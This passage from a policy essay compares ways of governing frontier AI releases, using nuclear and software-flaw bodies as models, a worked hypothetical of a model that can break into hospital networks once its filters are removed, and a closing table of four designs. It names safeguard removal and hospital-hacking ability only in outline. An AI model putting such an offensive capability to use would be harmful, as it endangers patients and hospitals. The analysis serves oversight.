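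INPO's power comes only partly from embarrassment. Operators have to carry insurance, and their mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and takes INPO's grades into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal regulator, can shut a plant down. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute.

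AI developers do not share the cost of one another's disasters in this way, and a competitor's disaster might even bring them new customers. If six developers had to split the cost of any catastrophe equally when one of their models caused it, a $3 billion disaster would cost each of them $500 million, so each would have a strong reason to inspect the others.

Another important difference is that most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so helping a badly run plant did not help a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has some of INPO's functions, but its members compete for the same customers and have no common insurer that could require them to stay members. Congress could create the insurance requirement and the shared liability, which might do more for a private standards body than hiring a well-known chief executive.

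#### Software flaws

In November 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by paying Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), where people could report attacks and security flaws.

CERT/CC contacts the makers of faulty software and helps them coordinate repairs with other affected companies. It normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. CERT/CC cannot order a repair, but makers know their customers will soon learn of the problem. Its authority comes largely from this deadline and from its neutrality, since it does not sell competing software.

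CERT/CC has never been the only organization that sets deadlines for disclosing security flaws. Google's security researchers, for example, set their own deadline of 90 days. The system still works because two researchers with different deadlines can both get the same flaw fixed.

This approach can work for some AI problems. A neutral centre could collect ways of getting round a model's safeguards, warn all the developers and publish after a deadline. Carnegie Mellon started a team for AI security incidents in 2023. The approach should work well for closed models, since their developers can repair them. It helps much less with the decision to release a model, because CERT/CC controls when information about a flaw becomes public, while the developer alone decides when to release the model. If the model's weights are already public, announcing a dangerous ability may help attackers more than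 defenders.

### One model under three designs

Suppose an American developer has sold access to a model through an API since the spring and plans to publish its weights in ten days. The developer trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and over the past three years it has earned $3 billion and spent $4 billion on AI. Outside testers find that the model can break into a typical hospital network once someone removes its filters. They think publication would lead to about 40 attacks in the first year, costing $50 million each, and they see a 5% chance of one attack that costs $3 billion.

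#### The agency

The developer is large enough to fall under Anthropic's framework, so the draft bill presumably covers it too. If its evaluator has just finished a review, the evaluator has to decide whether a 5% chance of a $3 billion attack is a "foreseeable, imminent risk". If it decides that it is, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. That leaves a week for the department to prepare a case and a judge to rule on it. If the evaluator's next review is in three months, the developer can publish the weights before anyone has to report anything.

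The 40 smaller attacks probably would not count, because the California law that Cimino cites requires the damage to come from a single incident. Only the large attack could justify a suspension, even though its expected cost is $150 million (5% of $3 billion) and the smaller attacks would cost $2 billion in total.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer would have to wait for the Energy Department's approval, however long that took. Officials would at least have seen the model already, because the developer would have needed approval before first selling access to it.

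#### The verifier

The FRONTIER Act gives the government more power over this developer but less warning. The developer's revenue and spending are both too low to make it "very large", so it does not need an IVO. It has to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor once a year to check that it follows the framework, and report catastrophic risks to the Under Secretary. The bill lists the release of weights as a change that can count as a "substantial modification". If a release counts, the developer has to publish a new report on the model's risks, but it may do so the same day.

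If the Secretary of Commerce learns of the plan in time, he can suspend the release for 45 days without going to a judge. He can then issue a 90-day order and renew it. Repeated renewals may become awkward, because the Secretary will have to make much the same finding every three months unless the developer changes the model or hospitals improve their defences.

If the developer is large enough to need an IVO, the IVO compares the model's benefits with its risk of catastrophe. If it expects the weights to save defenders $400 million, it will find the $150 million risk acceptable. Another IVO that puts the chance of the large attack at 20% will get an expected cost of $600 million and find the risk unacceptable. Neither has to count the 40 smaller attacks, because none of them is a catastrophe under the bill. Even the second IVO has to alert the Secretary only if it thinks the danger is imminent.

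The developer may argue that other open models already offer attackers the same help, and it is unclear whether this argument would succeed under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the developer. But the definition excludes information from a model only if people can find something similar in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that other open models are no excuse. A court or the Under Secretary would have to choose between these readings, and the choice would largely settle the baseline for judging open weights.

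#### The audit board

The board's methods would probably require auditors to test the model without its filters. Manheim and colleagues think auditors will likely need to do this for a model that others will be able to fine-tune. The auditors would report that the model can break into hospitals and that users can remove the safeguards. If the developer added a stronger filter during the audit, the report would still have to describe the original failure.

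The audit board would have no way to stop the release, so the developer could still publish the weights on schedule. Hospitals would at least know what to prepare for, and a hospital that was later attacked could use the audit in court to show that the developer had known of the danger. The board might also give the fullest account of the danger. Its report would probably include the 40 smaller attacks, since the auditors would not be limited to catastrophes.

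### The four designs and the five jobs

The table compares the four designs by the jobs that a body deciding on responsible release would have to do.

| | Bring the parties together | Agree what is at stake | Agree a test | Write the rule | Make it hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal agency** (Anthropic's framework and draft bill) | The law would oblige large developers to take part | Four risks in the June framework. The October draft allows a block for three causes, above a harm threshold | Mostly left to developers and their evaluators | Congress, with updates by the agency | Fines, and suspension by a judge in the October draft |
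| **Licensed verifiers** (FRONTIER Act) | The law would oblige very large developers to hire one | Catastrophes above a harm threshold, weighed against benefits | Each verifier proposes its own, and an official approves it | Congress and the Under Secretary, after public comment | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days, fines, and loss of a verifier's licence |
| **Audit standards board** | Developers, regulators, the public and people harmed by AI, if they agree to join | A wide range of harms, which the board keeps under review | The board writes and updates the methods | Left to lawmakers and regulators | Publication of failures, with no power to block |
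| **International agency** | Governments that choose to join | Members would have to negotiate red lines | Possibly through shared laboratories | A treaty or common conditions for market access | Loss of market access, which is weak against open weights |
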